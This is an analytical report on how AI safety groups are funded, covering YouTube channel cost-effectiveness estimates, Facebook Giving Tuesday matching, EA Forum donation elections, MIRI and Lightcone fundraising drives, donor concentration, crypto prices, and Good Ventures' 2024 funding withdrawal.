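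Trazzi also objected to the audience factor of 12 for Miles, three times the figure for Rational Animations. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly at social events in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Trazzi thought Miles came to mind partly because Miles had started so early. Abramovitch accepted that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, but defended the high score because many of Miles's viewers are young people interested in science and technology, though neither he nor Trazzi had a survey of the viewers.

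Michael Dickens, who had questioned PauseAI US about its lobbying, doubted that the hundredth minute someone watches matters nearly as much as the first. He used the original data to rank the channels by views per dollar instead.

| Channel | Views per dollar |
|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 |
| AI in Context | 36 |
| AI Species | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 |
| Robert Miles | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 |
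| Doom Debates | 1 |

Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a one-minute video. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes, but was unsure about 4 million. That implies an hour is worth roughly 17 to 25 two-minute views. His formula makes it worth 30, so it favours long videos somewhat more than his own judgment does. Correcting for this would not put the TikTok clips at the top unless they also got a better quality score.

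A more serious problem is that viewing time matters only if it leads to something. One commenter compared measuring it to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria it prevents. Trazzi cited Siliconversations, a channel that devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives about AI. About 80,000 views produced 2,000 emails. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations led to fewer emails, although he thought it might do more good in ways that are harder to measure.

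The Existential Risk Observatory, which publicises AI risk in traditional media, had tried using surveys to measure changes of opinion. Its founder reported an average lasting change of 22% among people who saw its work. Opinion change is closer to what donors care about than viewing time is. However, the founder's estimate that the group had persuaded 1.8 million people relied mostly on newspaper circulation, which he said probably overstated the number of readers.

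Shapira thought the method penalised young channels because they spend money before their audience grows. Abramovitch did not want to rely on creators' own growth forecasts, since every creator would have a reason to exaggerate. A reader raised the opposite concern, that anyone judging YouTube as a whole should also count channels that failed. The ranking covers channels that lasted long enough to attract notice, so its results are probably better than a donor should expect from a new channel.

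Chen's introduction to another version of the estimate, Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, disclosed that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might fund more of them. Mox, the San Francisco workspace where Abramovitch found some of the people he questioned, then used the estimate to promote a paid fellowship for 20 creators. Mox told applicants that a dollar bought about 120 viewer minutes and called this "remarkable efficiency". Abramovitch, however, had written that his post should not cause large shifts in funding.

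### What patrons change

Miles credited his patrons and the LTFF with letting him make good videos without chasing views. He released them irregularly and sometimes abandoned one halfway through, which would have been difficult if he had depended on YouTube advertising. But his grants were probably much larger than his patrons' payments, so it is hard to tell how much of this freedom came from the patrons.

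Patrons can also help a creator win grants. AXRP, which has received money from the LTFF and another grantmaker, tells listeners that their support diversifies its funding and shows funders that people value the podcast. A hundred patrons paying $5 a month may therefore be worth more to the host than the $500 they give, although there is no example of a funder making a grant because of them.

Shapira has sought institutional funding as well as viewers' donations. He applied unsuccessfully to the Future of Life Institute's media programme and said in February 2026 that he was about to try the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By April, he said in *Doom Debates!*, he was helping to choose the fund's grants as a recommender. In his August appeal, he told viewers that their help was especially useful then because new funders might appear within a few months.

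There is less evidence that patrons push creators to say what the patrons want to hear. Doom Debates invites people who give $1,000 or more into a private chat group where they can discuss its strategy and help shape the show, but Shapira believed that AI was very likely to be dangerous long before they started paying him. The clearest worry about audience pressure comes from SciencePetr's maker, who fears that chasing a larger audience could make his channel less serious. That pressure comes from YouTube's recommendations and would exist even if he had no patrons.

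In principle, small subscriptions are easier to predict than occasional large gifts. Shapira's subscriptions bring in $4,700 a year, enough to pay his producer for about two weeks. He can plan around that amount fairly safely, but keeping a producer through 2027 depends on the few viewers who can give tens of thousands of dollars.

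## Giving Tuesday matches and the EA Forum's donation elections

During giving season, AI safety groups have joined events in which they compete with charities of every kind for a fixed pot of money. Detailed results are available for two of these events. One was Facebook's Giving Tuesday match. The other is the donation election on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

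### How Facebook's match worked

Each year from 2016 to 2021, Facebook set aside a fixed sum to match donations made on its site on Giving Tuesday. In most years the match opened at 8:00 a.m. Eastern time. Facebook matched donations dollar for dollar, in the order they arrived, until the money ran out. Nearly any registered American charity could take part.

In 2018, the Giving Tuesday matching fund for donations on Facebook held $7 million. It matched gifts dollar for dollar and ran out in about 16 seconds, covering less than 6% of the $125 million people gave on Facebook that day.

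Facebook matched up to $20,000 per donor, but it usually limited a single gift to $2,499. Anyone who wanted the full $20,000 had to make eight separate gifts in those few seconds. Facebook also capped the match for each charity, at $250,000 in 2018 and $100,000 in 2019.

Facebook changed the rules again in 2020, matching only the first $2 million of gifts in full and then adding ten cents per dollar to the next $50 million. The full match ran out in two seconds, and the smaller one lasted more than three hours.

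*Giving Tuesday 2020* (2020), a donor's blog post, explains that Facebook was going to give the matching money to some charity anyway, but a fast donor could decide which one. As with the LTFF's match, the benefit depended on where the money would otherwise have gone. If an average charity does a tenth as much good per dollar as the donor's favourite, a fully matched dollar does 1.9 times as much good as an unmatched one, with the extra 0.9 coming from redirecting Facebook's dollar.

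### Coaching donors to give in the first second

A volunteer group called EA Giving Tuesday began coordinating donors in 2017, less than a week before the event. About 183 people created fundraising pages and pledged gifts on a shared spreadsheet. The matching funds ran out after 86 seconds, much sooner than the volunteers had expected, and Facebook matched only 13% of what the donors gave.

The same blogger's post the next year, *Facebook Donation Match* (2018), observed that Facebook was more or less distributing money according to how organised each charity's donors were. The volunteers therefore tried to coordinate their donors very closely. In *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019), for example, MIRI told supporters to save a card on Facebook, test it with small gifts and set a clock by an accurate time site. On the morning, they were to fill in the donation form 10 to 20 minutes early and click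 at 5:00:00. Large donors needed a browser tab for each gift. One MIRI supporter had made eight gifts within 21 seconds the year before, and Facebook matched five of them.

By 2020, EA Giving Tuesday had six versions of its instructions for different countries and gift sizes, and a simulator that timed practice clicks. The simulator also prepared donors for a confirmation box that sometimes appeared for gifts of $500 or more. Donors would lose time if they didn't expect the box, but might click too early if they expected it and it didn't appear. As the start approached, volunteers tested Facebook's payment system every three minutes and had emails and text messages ready in case anything changed.

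In 2019, EA Giving Tuesday told large donors how to raise their limit on a single gift, but Facebook cut the limit back to $2,499 about half an hour before the start. Donors had pledged $1.3 million and gave $1.1 million, and the late change probably explains some of the difference. In 2018, the group's videos suggested clicking a second or two early, until a volunteer realised the night before that Facebook might not match those gifts. EA Giving Tuesday estimated that the error could have cost up to $100,000.

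The organisers also avoided publicity outside the movement. They turned down two chances of favourable press coverage in 2018 and kept the words "Giving Tuesday" out of the name of their Facebook group. If other charities' donors had followed the same instructions, the matching money would have run out even sooner.

### What the match raised

The table combines yearly results from *EA Giving Tuesday will likely hibernate in 2022* (Jamer, 2022) with details of Facebook's matching funds from an FAQ by EA Giving Tuesday (2021). The last column divides Facebook's total matching funds by everything people gave on its platform that day.

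| Year | Full match available | Lasted | Given through EA Giving Tuesday | Matched | Match rate | Rate across Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2M | 86 seconds | $379,000 | $48,000 | 13% | 4% |
| 2018 | $7M | 16 seconds | $719,000 | $469,000 | 65% | 6% |
| 2019 | $7M | 14 seconds | $1.1M | $563,000 | 52% | 6% |
| 2020 | $2M | 2 seconds | $1.6M | $412,000 | 25% | 5% |
| 2021 | $2M | — | $1.4M | $411,000 | 29% | — |

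The matched sums for 2020 and 2021 include some money from the 10% match. Over the five years, donors gave about $5.2 million and drew $1.9 million from Facebook. They did far better than Facebook's donors as a whole in every year with available figures, even in 2017, when they had hardly prepared.

AI safety groups received only a small part of this money. In 2017, MIRI reported $48,422 in gifts and $11,372 in matching money. It received more through the volunteers' pages than any other charity, but the match was less than half a percent of the $2.5 million it raised that winter. Another group, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, received a $1,000 match. Animal and global poverty charities received three-quarters of the donations.

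MIRI's match grew to $40,072 in 2018 and $45,915 in 2019. MIRI had hoped to reach Facebook's $100,000 limit in 2019, and donors gave $77,325 on the day, but many of their gifts arrived too late to be matched. Together, the gifts and the match made up a fifth of the total raised in that year's disappointing drive. In 2021, one of the years it ran no drive, MIRI still took part in Giving Tuesday because this took much less staff work than a full appeal.

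In 2020 the project took 297 paid hours and at least 466 volunteer hours, and it brought in about $540 of matching money per hour worked. In a survey after the event, donors responsible for 44% of the money said they would definitely or probably have tried for the match without any help. But they expected to get only about $125,000 of gifts in quickly enough for the full match.

David Reinstein, commenting on Jamer's post, estimated that a year like 2020 would bring effective charities about $243,000 that they would not otherwise receive, for about $25,000 of organisers' time and expenses. He made the estimate in about 20 minutes and had to guess how much donors would manage without the organisers' help. Even if the true gain were half as large, it would be almost five times the cost.

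The match also persuaded some people to give more. Donors in 2018 said they would not otherwise have given 12% of the money they gave, or about $85,000, that year or the next. This figure is less reliable than the amount matched because it relies on donors' guesses about what they would have done.

### Why the effort ended

Running the project got harder as the full match shrank. According to Rethink Charity's *fiscal sponsorship* page, the project had a $14,700 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund for 2021, and donations that year came to $1.3 million, slightly below Jamer's figure. Jamer and two hired specialists worked about 750 paid hours between them, two and a half times as many as in 2020, while the match stayed the same. The project also had to train new people almost every year, because the work was seasonal and nobody knew until autumn whether Facebook would offer a match.

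In August 2022 the charity that hosted the project announced that it could no longer run it. Giving What We Can and another group, One for the World, agreed to organise a smaller version. Then Facebook's parent company, Meta, changed the rules. It would match only the second payment of new monthly donations, up to $100 per donor, so a donor had to give $200 to bring in $100. EA Giving Tuesday (2022) said that matching also seemed to depend more on chance than on speed, which left little for volunteers to coordinate, and recommended shutting the project down that year and in future years.

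At $100 each, it would have taken more than 4,000 donors to bring in as much as 466 donors had in 2020.

### How a donation election works

In the EA Forum's donation election, readers vote on where to send a shared fund. People donate to the fund, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the Forum, adds some of its own money. Anyone who created an account before the organisers announced the event can vote, whether or not they have donated.

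Since 2024, voters have ranked as many candidates as they like. The organisers count each voter's top choice and remove the candidate with the fewest votes. Each of those votes then moves to the voter's next remaining choice. This continues until three candidates are left, who share the fund in proportion to their final votes.

*2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) describes the last elimination that year, when the Against Malaria Foundation had the fewest votes of the four remaining charities. Of its votes, 27 went to Rethink Priorities, a research group, 11 to the EA Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to the Shrimp Welfare Project. The vote totals below are calculated from those transfers and the shares of the prize.

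| | Before | Transferred | Final votes | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 106 | 27 | 133 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 105 | 11 | 116 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 100 | 10 | 110 | $7,844 |

Rethink Priorities had been leading by one vote. The transfer raised its prize by about $760 over what it would have received under the earlier totals. The other 126 of the 485 voters had ranked none of the three winners, so their votes did not affect how the money was divided.

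### How AI safety groups have done

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 341 | 485 | 314 |
| Fund | $34,856 | $25,599 | $15,213 |
| Winners | Rethink Priorities; Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities; EA Animal Welfare Fund | Rethink Priorities; EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project | EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project; Against Malaria Foundation |

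No dedicated AI safety group won in any of these years, although one winner, Rethink Priorities, does some work on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund came closest, finishing fourth of 24 candidates in 2023 while its separate appeal for Open Philanthropy's match was still running. MIRI came 15th that year.

In the 2023 election, voters divided points among the candidates instead of ranking them. Candidates working on catastrophic risks, including AI, received 22% of the points in the initial count but none of the money, because none of them reached the final three. If the organisers had divided the fund in proportion to the initial points, the Long-Term Future Fund would have received about $3,500 and MIRI about $1,000.

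Some voters supported other causes even though they considered AI very important. Several people who worked on catastrophic risks voted for animal or health charities because they thought those charities needed money more, while their own field needed people. One voter who worked on AI risk wanted the movement to keep helping animals that were suffering now. The results are weak evidence that Forum users doubt the value of AI safety work.

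PauseAI US was among the top six in 2024. It was the first choice of 43 voters, more than the Shrimp Welfare Project (36) or Rethink Priorities (32). But only 166 people ranked PauseAI US at all, compared with 249 for Rethink Priorities, which gained many more votes as other candidates were eliminated.

PauseAI US also had strong opponents. Of the 44 voters who ranked every candidate, ten put it last, twice as many as for any other group. With nearly 40 candidates, each would get about one last place by chance. The reader who counted these votes thought the last places were mostly noise, but took PauseAI US's ten as some evidence that it was unusually polarising. Voters who ranked everyone are probably not typical, but the pattern fits the comments on the Forum, where opinions of the group ranged from pivotal to harmful.

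*Meet the Candidates* (Tremlett and Valerie, 2025) lists 48 candidates in the 2025 donation election, of which three come under AI safety: Apart Research, Forethought and MATS. A few others, such as Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, funded AI work among other things. To stand, a group had to post about its finances on the Forum during a specific week in November. MIRI and Lightcone, which both appealed for money that December, were not on the ballot.

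Winning would not have changed much for any of the three. Tremlett (2025), in *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, gives the top prize as $6,693.75.

| Group | What it wanted money for | What the top prize would have covered |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | $5,000 for each research fellow | One fellow, with about $1,700 left over |
| MATS | $40,800 for each additional fellow | About a sixth of one |
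| Forethought | $3.9M for its expansion plan | Less than 0.2% |

### What the elections do besides award prizes

The prize is partly a way to get charities to explain their funding gaps and their plans for extra money, which they post during marginal funding week, the week before voting. Readers can then compare funding a MATS fellow with buying malaria nets or devices for stunning shrimp. The posts also give small AI safety groups a chance to reach people who are already deciding where to give.

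The organisers estimate that posts during the 2024 giving season raised between $130,000 and $150,000 for the groups that wrote them, five to six times the prize money. That total covers every cause, and AI safety groups may have received only a little of it. It is hard to know which donors would have given without reading a post. One known exception is the donor who gave extra to PauseAI US after seeing the group's standing in the election.

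In 2023, 32% of voters said the Forum's giving season had changed their donation priorities, though only 16 people said the change was noticeable or total. Voters whose priorities had changed gave fewer points to MIRI than those whose priorities had not, and more to animal charities and Rethink Priorities. The numbers are small and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the results suggest that more discussion does not automatically help AI safety groups.

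Turnout is modest too. The 341 voters in 2023 were about 8% of the people who used the Forum that November. Some users told the organisers they did not feel qualified to vote.

### Objections to the voting and the match

Several readers have objected to counting only top choices in each round. A charity that every voter ranked second would be eliminated immediately, because nobody had ranked it first. One critic recounted the 2024 votes by comparing the candidates in pairs. The same three charities won, but the Shrimp Welfare Project came first instead of third. In its pairings with each of the other two, just over half of the voters with a preference ranked it higher. Under the critic's method of dividing the fund, it would have received $8,636, about $800 more than it did.

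Another reader replied that getting people to discuss charities and learning what they prefer probably mattered more than distributing the money precisely. For AI safety groups, the limit of three winners has mattered more than their order. After the 2023 election, one reader leaned towards averaging everyone's allocations, perhaps with a minimum payment, which would give smaller causes a share. The organiser of that election also thought that removing the limit of three should be the first change.

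People with a strong view about where money should go have little reason to give to the fund. *Donation Election Fund*, the 2025 appeal, advises anyone who knows of a better opportunity to donate directly to that instead. This advice applies especially to people who want to support AI safety, since their money would have gone to other causes in all three years.

CEA matched the first $5,000 one to one, and the appeal is also candid that this match would probably fill up quickly, so a donor who gave $20 was unlikely to add $40 to the fund. If the $15,213 total includes the match, the 44 donors gave about $10,200, twice what they needed to claim the full match. Nobody who gave less than about $5,200 changed how much CEA paid. Donors as a group did affect where the match money went, since CEA could otherwise have used it for its own work.

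## How much the drives raised, and from whom

Before matching, most of the larger drives have raised between $500,000 and about $2 million from a few hundred people. In the table below, two figures in one cell are the lowest and highest targets the group published, and a dash means there is no reliable figure. The mean gift excludes matching money. The last column shows the total, including the match, divided by a year's planned spending.

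| Drive | Target | Direct gifts | Match | Share of target | Donors | Mean gift | Share of a year's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, summer 2015 | $250,000 to $6M | $631,957 | None | 253% to 11% | 263 | $2,400 | 39% |
| MIRI, autumn 2016 | $750,000 to $1.25M | $589,248 | Employers only | 79% to 47% | 251 | $2,300 | 28% |
| MIRI, December 2017 | $625,000 to $1.25M | $2,204,625 | $300,000 | 401% to 200% | 358 | $6,200 | 89% |
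| MIRI, late 2018 | $500,000 to $1.2M | About $600,000 | About $352,000 | 190% to 79% | 348 | $1,700 | 20% |
| MIRI, December 2019 | $1M | About $555,000 | $45,915 | 60% | At least 259 | $2,100 | 9% |
| LTFF, August to December 2023 | $6.2M with match | At least $1.75M | $3.5M | 85% | — | — | 42% |
| PauseAI US, late 2024 | $150,000 | $100,000 | — | 67% | — | — | 33% |
| Lightcone, winter 2024–25 | $3M | $2.1M | — | 70% | About 600 | $3,500 | 39% |
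| AI Safety Camp, early 2025 | $15,000 to $300,000 | $45,115 | — | 301% to 15% | — | — | — |
| MIRI, December 2025 | $6M to $10M | $1,802,437 | $1.6M | 57% to 34% | About 350 | $5,150 | 43% |
| Lightcone, from December 2025 | $1.4M to $3M | $1,458,355 | About $182,000 | 117% to 55% | 69 | $21,100 | 31% |

The share of its target that a drive raised mostly reflects how ambitious the target was. AI Safety Camp raised three times its lowest target but less than a sixth of its highest. MIRI's 2018 drive raised a far larger share of its target than its 2025 drive did, but a third as much from donors.

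The budget column better shows how much each group relied on its drive, but the figures for Lightcone and the LTFF need some care. Lighthaven's customers pay more than half of Lightcone's costs. Of the remaining costs, the first drive covered 72% and the second about 82%. The LTFF's 42% assumes spending of $1 million a month. At the rate the LTFF actually paid out grants, the drive and its match covered nearly eleven months.

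The last row uses Lightcone Infrastructure's Every.org counter from August 2026. The counter probably misses many smaller gifts, which would make the mean gift in that row too high.

### How much came from the largest gifts

The number of donors is a poor predictor of the total raised. MIRI had 358 donors in 2017 and 348 in 2018, but the 2017 donors gave nearly four times as much. The difference came mainly from a few of the largest donors.

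The mean gift also overstates what a typical donor gave. In 2017 the mean was about $6,200, but the median was below $500, since around 235 of the 358 donors gave less than that. Based on MIRI's published size bands, the roughly 50 donors who gave $5,000 or more supplied about nine-tenths of the money, including the match.

MIRI did not break down its 2025 donations by size, except to say that about 50 of its 350 donors gave roughly $5,000 or more. The 2017 figures allow a rough estimate of those donors' share. Donors below $5,000 that year gave at most about $750 on average. If the 300 smaller donors of 2025 gave the same on average, the top 50 supplied 88% of the money from direct gifts. If the smaller donors gave twice that much, the top 50 supplied three-quarters.

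Other drives and groups have been at least as dependent on large gifts, with one exception.

| Drive or donor list | Largest donors | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2017 | 5 of 358 | 57% |
| MIRI, 2019 | 2 of at least 259 | 17% to 33% |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | 1 | About 90% |
| Doom Debates, to September 2026 | 1 of 78 | 52% to 75% |
| Lightcone, all years to June 2026 | 2 of 73 | 45% |
| Lightcone, all years to June 2026 | 11 of 73 | 80% |

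Donations to MIRI's 2019 drive were less concentrated among large donors than those to the other drives, but it was also one of MIRI's weaker drives. MIRI received only two gifts above $50,000 that year and none above $100,000. A drive may be less concentrated simply because the usual large donors did not give.

The Lightcone figures come from the donor leaderboard on LessWrong, which lists 73 names and a total of about $4.43 million. The leaderboard covers lifetime giving rather than one drive, and donors choose whether to appear. The two largest gifts, from Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, came before the public drives.

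Without those two, nine donors who each gave $100,000 or more account for 63% of the remaining total. The list leaves out donors who gave less than $1,000, which inflates that share slightly. Adding 500 of them at $500 each would lower it to 57%. Another 27 people and companies that gave at least $5,000 are listed without amounts, so the true share could also be higher.

Such dependence makes planning difficult. In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), Soares wrote that MIRI mainly wanted steady money for researchers' salaries. Individual donors' gifts could vary as long as the total stayed steady. If the total swung a lot from year to year, he wrote, MIRI would have to save more before hiring. The largest of MIRI's next three drives raised four times as much as the smallest.

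### Who the donors are

The groups share many of their largest supporters. Eight of the eleven people who have given Lightcone $100,000 or more also appear on MIRI's list of top contributors, and those eight gave two-thirds of the money on Lightcone's leaderboard. Two groups that hold drives in the same December may therefore be asking the same few people for money, although there is no evidence that a gift to one reduced a gift to the other.

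Cryptocurrency is the most common source of wealth among MIRI's largest donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000, including foundations. Four or five of them are cryptocurrency investors or developers. The count is uncertain because MIRI lists anonymous Ethereum investors from 2017 and 2021 separately, but its 2021 announcement described them as the same person. The other contributors include Loren Merritt, who wrote widely used video software, and Jaan Tallinn.

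Below that level, software workers and AI researchers are common among the donors who can be identified. Blake Borgeson, who has given MIRI more than $500,000 and Lightcone $150,000, led machine learning at a drug company he co-founded. Employer matching gives a rough idea of how many donors work for large companies. MIRI received over $62,000 in matching money from employers during the 2018 drive. If the employers matched gifts dollar for dollar, their staff gave about a tenth of the money that drive raised in direct gifts.

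Some donors work for groups that run fundraising drives themselves. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, has given it $290,750, the fourth-largest total on its leaderboard. Nate Soares of MIRI has given Lightcone $51,365. Liron Shapira of Doom Debates has given MIRI more than $26,000 over the years.

Forum readers make up much of the rest, at least for Lightcone Infrastructure. In its second appeal, Lightcone repeated an estimate that LessWrong has between 3,000 and 30,000 active users by social networks' standards. If all 600 donors to the first drive were active users, between 2% and 20% of them gave. Even 2% is twice the share of paying viewers, 1%, that Shapira used as an illustration.

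Not all of these people consider themselves effective altruists. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) lists the donations of someone who no longer does and who has mixed feelings about the movement's attitude to giving. This donor drew up the list while deciding whether to join a donation round for OpenAI shares.

Most donors are probably American. Donors outside the United States supplied 20% of MIRI's support in 2016 and 42% in 2017 (25% without one very large Ethereum gift). Donors abroad have more trouble getting tax relief. One charity that passes British gifts to American groups accepts a minimum of $1,000 and charges at least $250, so fees take a quarter of the smallest gift.

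### What donors say about their reasons

Many of Lightcone's donors describe their gifts as repayment. One gave $5,000 partly because LessWrong had helped them move from academic mathematics into AI safety research. They found it hard to put a price on what they had learned, but could easily see how it had affected their income. Another already gave $50 a month, about what they spent on newsletters, for the entertainment they got from the site. They added far more during the second drive because they thought Lightcone was inexplicably underfunded for something so important.

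One donor gave about $5,000 in shares, or two weeks' earnings, because they thought members of the LessWrong community were "on to something here", rather than out of gratitude. They had considered saying that LessWrong had made them more productive, but decided this was untrue because they had spent much more than two weeks of the year on the community and were exhausted.

Some donors gave despite serious doubts. A couple who gave $10,000 called Lightcone one of the best places to donate, but one of them worried that politicians might take the danger of AI less seriously because the people best known for warning about it seem odd, and that this harm could outweigh all of Lightcone's good work.

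A supporter who preferred policy groups explained the choice with invented numbers. In the example, ten kinds of AI safety work each produce one unit of good, and Lightcone makes all of them 20% better, so a donation to Lightcone is worth two units. If good policy work is worth five, a donation to Lightcone does more good than one to the average safety group but less than one to a good policy group. This ranking depends almost entirely on the assumed values of 20% and five units.

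Donors to the LTFF cited less personal reasons, which makes sense because a fund has no readers who would give out of gratitude. In the comments on Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund* page on Manifund, they mentioned the fund's past grants, its shortage of money and the two-for-one match.

All these statements come from people who chose to explain themselves in public, often while the drive was still running and partly to encourage others. Donors who gave $50 and wrote nothing may have had different motives.

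### Do gifts follow cryptocurrency and share prices?

MIRI has blamed weak cryptocurrency prices for disappointing drives, and the LTFF blamed both cryptocurrency and technology shares in 2023. The table compares MIRI's direct gifts with the price of ether (ETH) and the change in the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies. The prices are rounded market prices at the start and end of each calendar year.

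| Year | Direct gifts to MIRI's drive | Price of ether | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.59M | $1 to $8 | +8% |
| 2017 | $2.20M | $8 to $750 | +28% |
| 2018 | $0.60M | $750 to $130 | −4% |
| 2019 | $0.56M | $130 to $130 | +35% |
| 2025 | $1.80M | $3,300 to $3,000 | +20% |

Share prices explain very little of how much MIRI's donors gave each year. The Nasdaq had its best year of the five in 2019, when they gave the least. Shares also did very well in 2017, when cryptocurrency giving to MIRI soared. MIRI raised $5.85 million that year, 42% of it in cryptocurrency. Excluding the cryptocurrency and the grants from Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, it raised about $1.9 million, only around a tenth more than the comparable figure for 2016.

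The link with cryptocurrency is stronger, but it appears mainly in exceptional booms. Ether also rose eightfold in 2016, but MIRI's drive that autumn still missed its target. In 2025 ether fell slightly, yet donors gave three times as much as in 2019. MIRI had published a bestselling book and had a much larger match in 2025, so prices may still have had some effect, but they were clearly not decisive.

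Buterin's gifts are the clearest case. His two gifts to MIRI during the 2017 and 2021 booms make up 95% of the total it credits to him. The second works out to about $4,170 per ether, roughly twenty times the price a year earlier. MIRI received it when no drive was running, so a boom can evidently bring in large gifts without a public appeal.

After the 2019 drive, several donors told MIRI they were waiting for ether to recover before giving. They may have been comparing the price with its past peak rather than with the previous year's price. The Tor Project, which makes privacy software, also thought a fall in bitcoin late in 2019 had reduced its donations. Its year-end campaign raised just $33,000 in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin had nearly doubled over 2019 as a whole but had lost almost half its value since the summer.

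Even some of the largest holders are exceptions. MIRI lists a new anonymous Ethereum investor among its biggest contributors for 2026. This is probably the person who completed MIRI's target that January with a $2.9 million gift, after prices had fallen for several months.

The LTFF's explanation is harder to test. In 2022 ether lost about two-thirds of its value and the Nasdaq lost a third, but FTX also collapsed that November. Its collapse lowered cryptocurrency prices, took money from its customers and damaged trust in effective altruism at about the same time. By August 2023, when the fund appealed for donations, technology shares had recovered much of their loss.

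Lightcone's results loosely fit the theory. Bitcoin more than doubled in the year leading up to its first drive and fell slightly in the year leading up to its second. Shares matter to Lightcone more directly, because some donors give it stock or stakes in private companies. Lightcone can't spend that money until it finds a buyer, and it expected to wait until 2026 to sell some of the private shares from its first drive.

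### Public giving beside institutional grants

The direct gifts in the first table total about $11.8 million over ten years, an amount Coefficient Giving gives away in less than eleven days at its 2025 rate. Manifund's estimates for the main institutional funders total about $566 million for 2025 alone, including some money counted twice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a closer comparison, since it supports many of the same groups. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* puts SFF's 2025 round at $34.3 million, of which about $29.5 million (86%) went to AI safety. Donors gave MIRI and Lightcone about $3.3 million in the drives that opened that December, a ninth of that AI safety funding. The same page values Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute at $665.8 million, more than fifty times the direct gifts in all eleven drives.

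## What the appeals show about what large funders decline

A public drive does not always mean that large funders have rejected the group, even though those funders have far more money than public drives raise. Among eleven of the main drives since 2015, three clearly followed a large funder's refusal: both of Lightcone's and the one PauseAI US ran in late 2024. MIRI ran four of the others, from 2016 to 2019, while Open Philanthropy was supporting it.

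A public appeal is stronger evidence that large funders turned a group down when few groups appeal for other reasons. Suppose large funders turn down 20 groups out of 100, and half of those 20 then ask the public for money. If a quarter of the other 80 also appeal, only 10 of the 30 appeals follow a refusal, so learning that a group has appealed raises the chance that it was turned down from 20% to 33%. If only 5% of the other 80 appeal, the chance rises to 71% (10 of 14 appeals). A routine December drive is more like the first case. An emergency appeal from a group with a month's money left is closer to the second, though it still doesn't show donors why the funder said no.

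### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had added new areas quickly, which stretched it "too thin" because each one took its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. It wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that it hoped other donors would take some of them on. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

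Open Philanthropy shared the news on the EA Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) and apologised to the grantees for the surprise. It called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. Its staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, so it expected other donors to find better opportunities. One example of work Good Ventures would not fund was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could matter morally. Neither organisation's announcement included a full list, but one reader compiled a partial one: wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, digital minds and gene editing.

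The cut was small for Good Ventures but could be very large for a grantee. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before. That implies roughly $650 million in 2024, 5% of which is about $33 million. Lightcone needed about $2 million from donors for all of 2026.

Dustin Moskovitz gave his own reasons in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital", and that he had cut areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. He thought readers were wrong to reduce this to a fear of bad publicity. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough, because he had disagreed too often with how grants turned out. He wrote "I don't want to be responsible for that community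 anymore" about the rationality community, the network of people around LessWrong. His position was the same even if supporting the community would probably do more good than harm.

One reader suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent grantmaker, which could then fund unusual projects without involving Moskovitz. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still blamed him, and a public statement barely helped. A donor with this experience might avoid a group because of what it could do later, even if he likes what it does now.

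Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025. It became open again to work on digital minds, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, judging some proposals case by case. A group it turned down in 2024 for working on one of these subjects might therefore have had a chance of funding by the end of 2025.

### Lightcone's account and Eli Rose's comment

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that the Coefficient Giving staff who evaluate it think it is probably still highly cost-effective but cannot recommend grants because of "political/reputational constraints of their funders". Lightcone also quoted Open Philanthropy's Eli Rose, who wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, had been "strongly positive" for his team's goals and would probably remain so into the medium term.

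Rose's comment supports only part of Lightcone's statement. He was writing about two websites, while Lightcone also runs Lighthaven and works on public campaigns. He was also judging the sites' overall achievements, and had separately guessed that extra money would do much less for LessWrong than the average figures suggested. His quoted comment does not explain why the grants stopped.

Moskovitz's comments are better evidence on that point. Oliver Habryka told him that the new policy worked like a blacklist of "specific methods, associations or conclusions" and seemed to exclude Lightcone even though it worked on AI safety. Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying and answered that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed", because he could not get to know every grantee and still felt responsible for all of them. This fits Lightcone's account fairly well, although Moskovitz cited his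 own lack of conviction as well as outside pressure.

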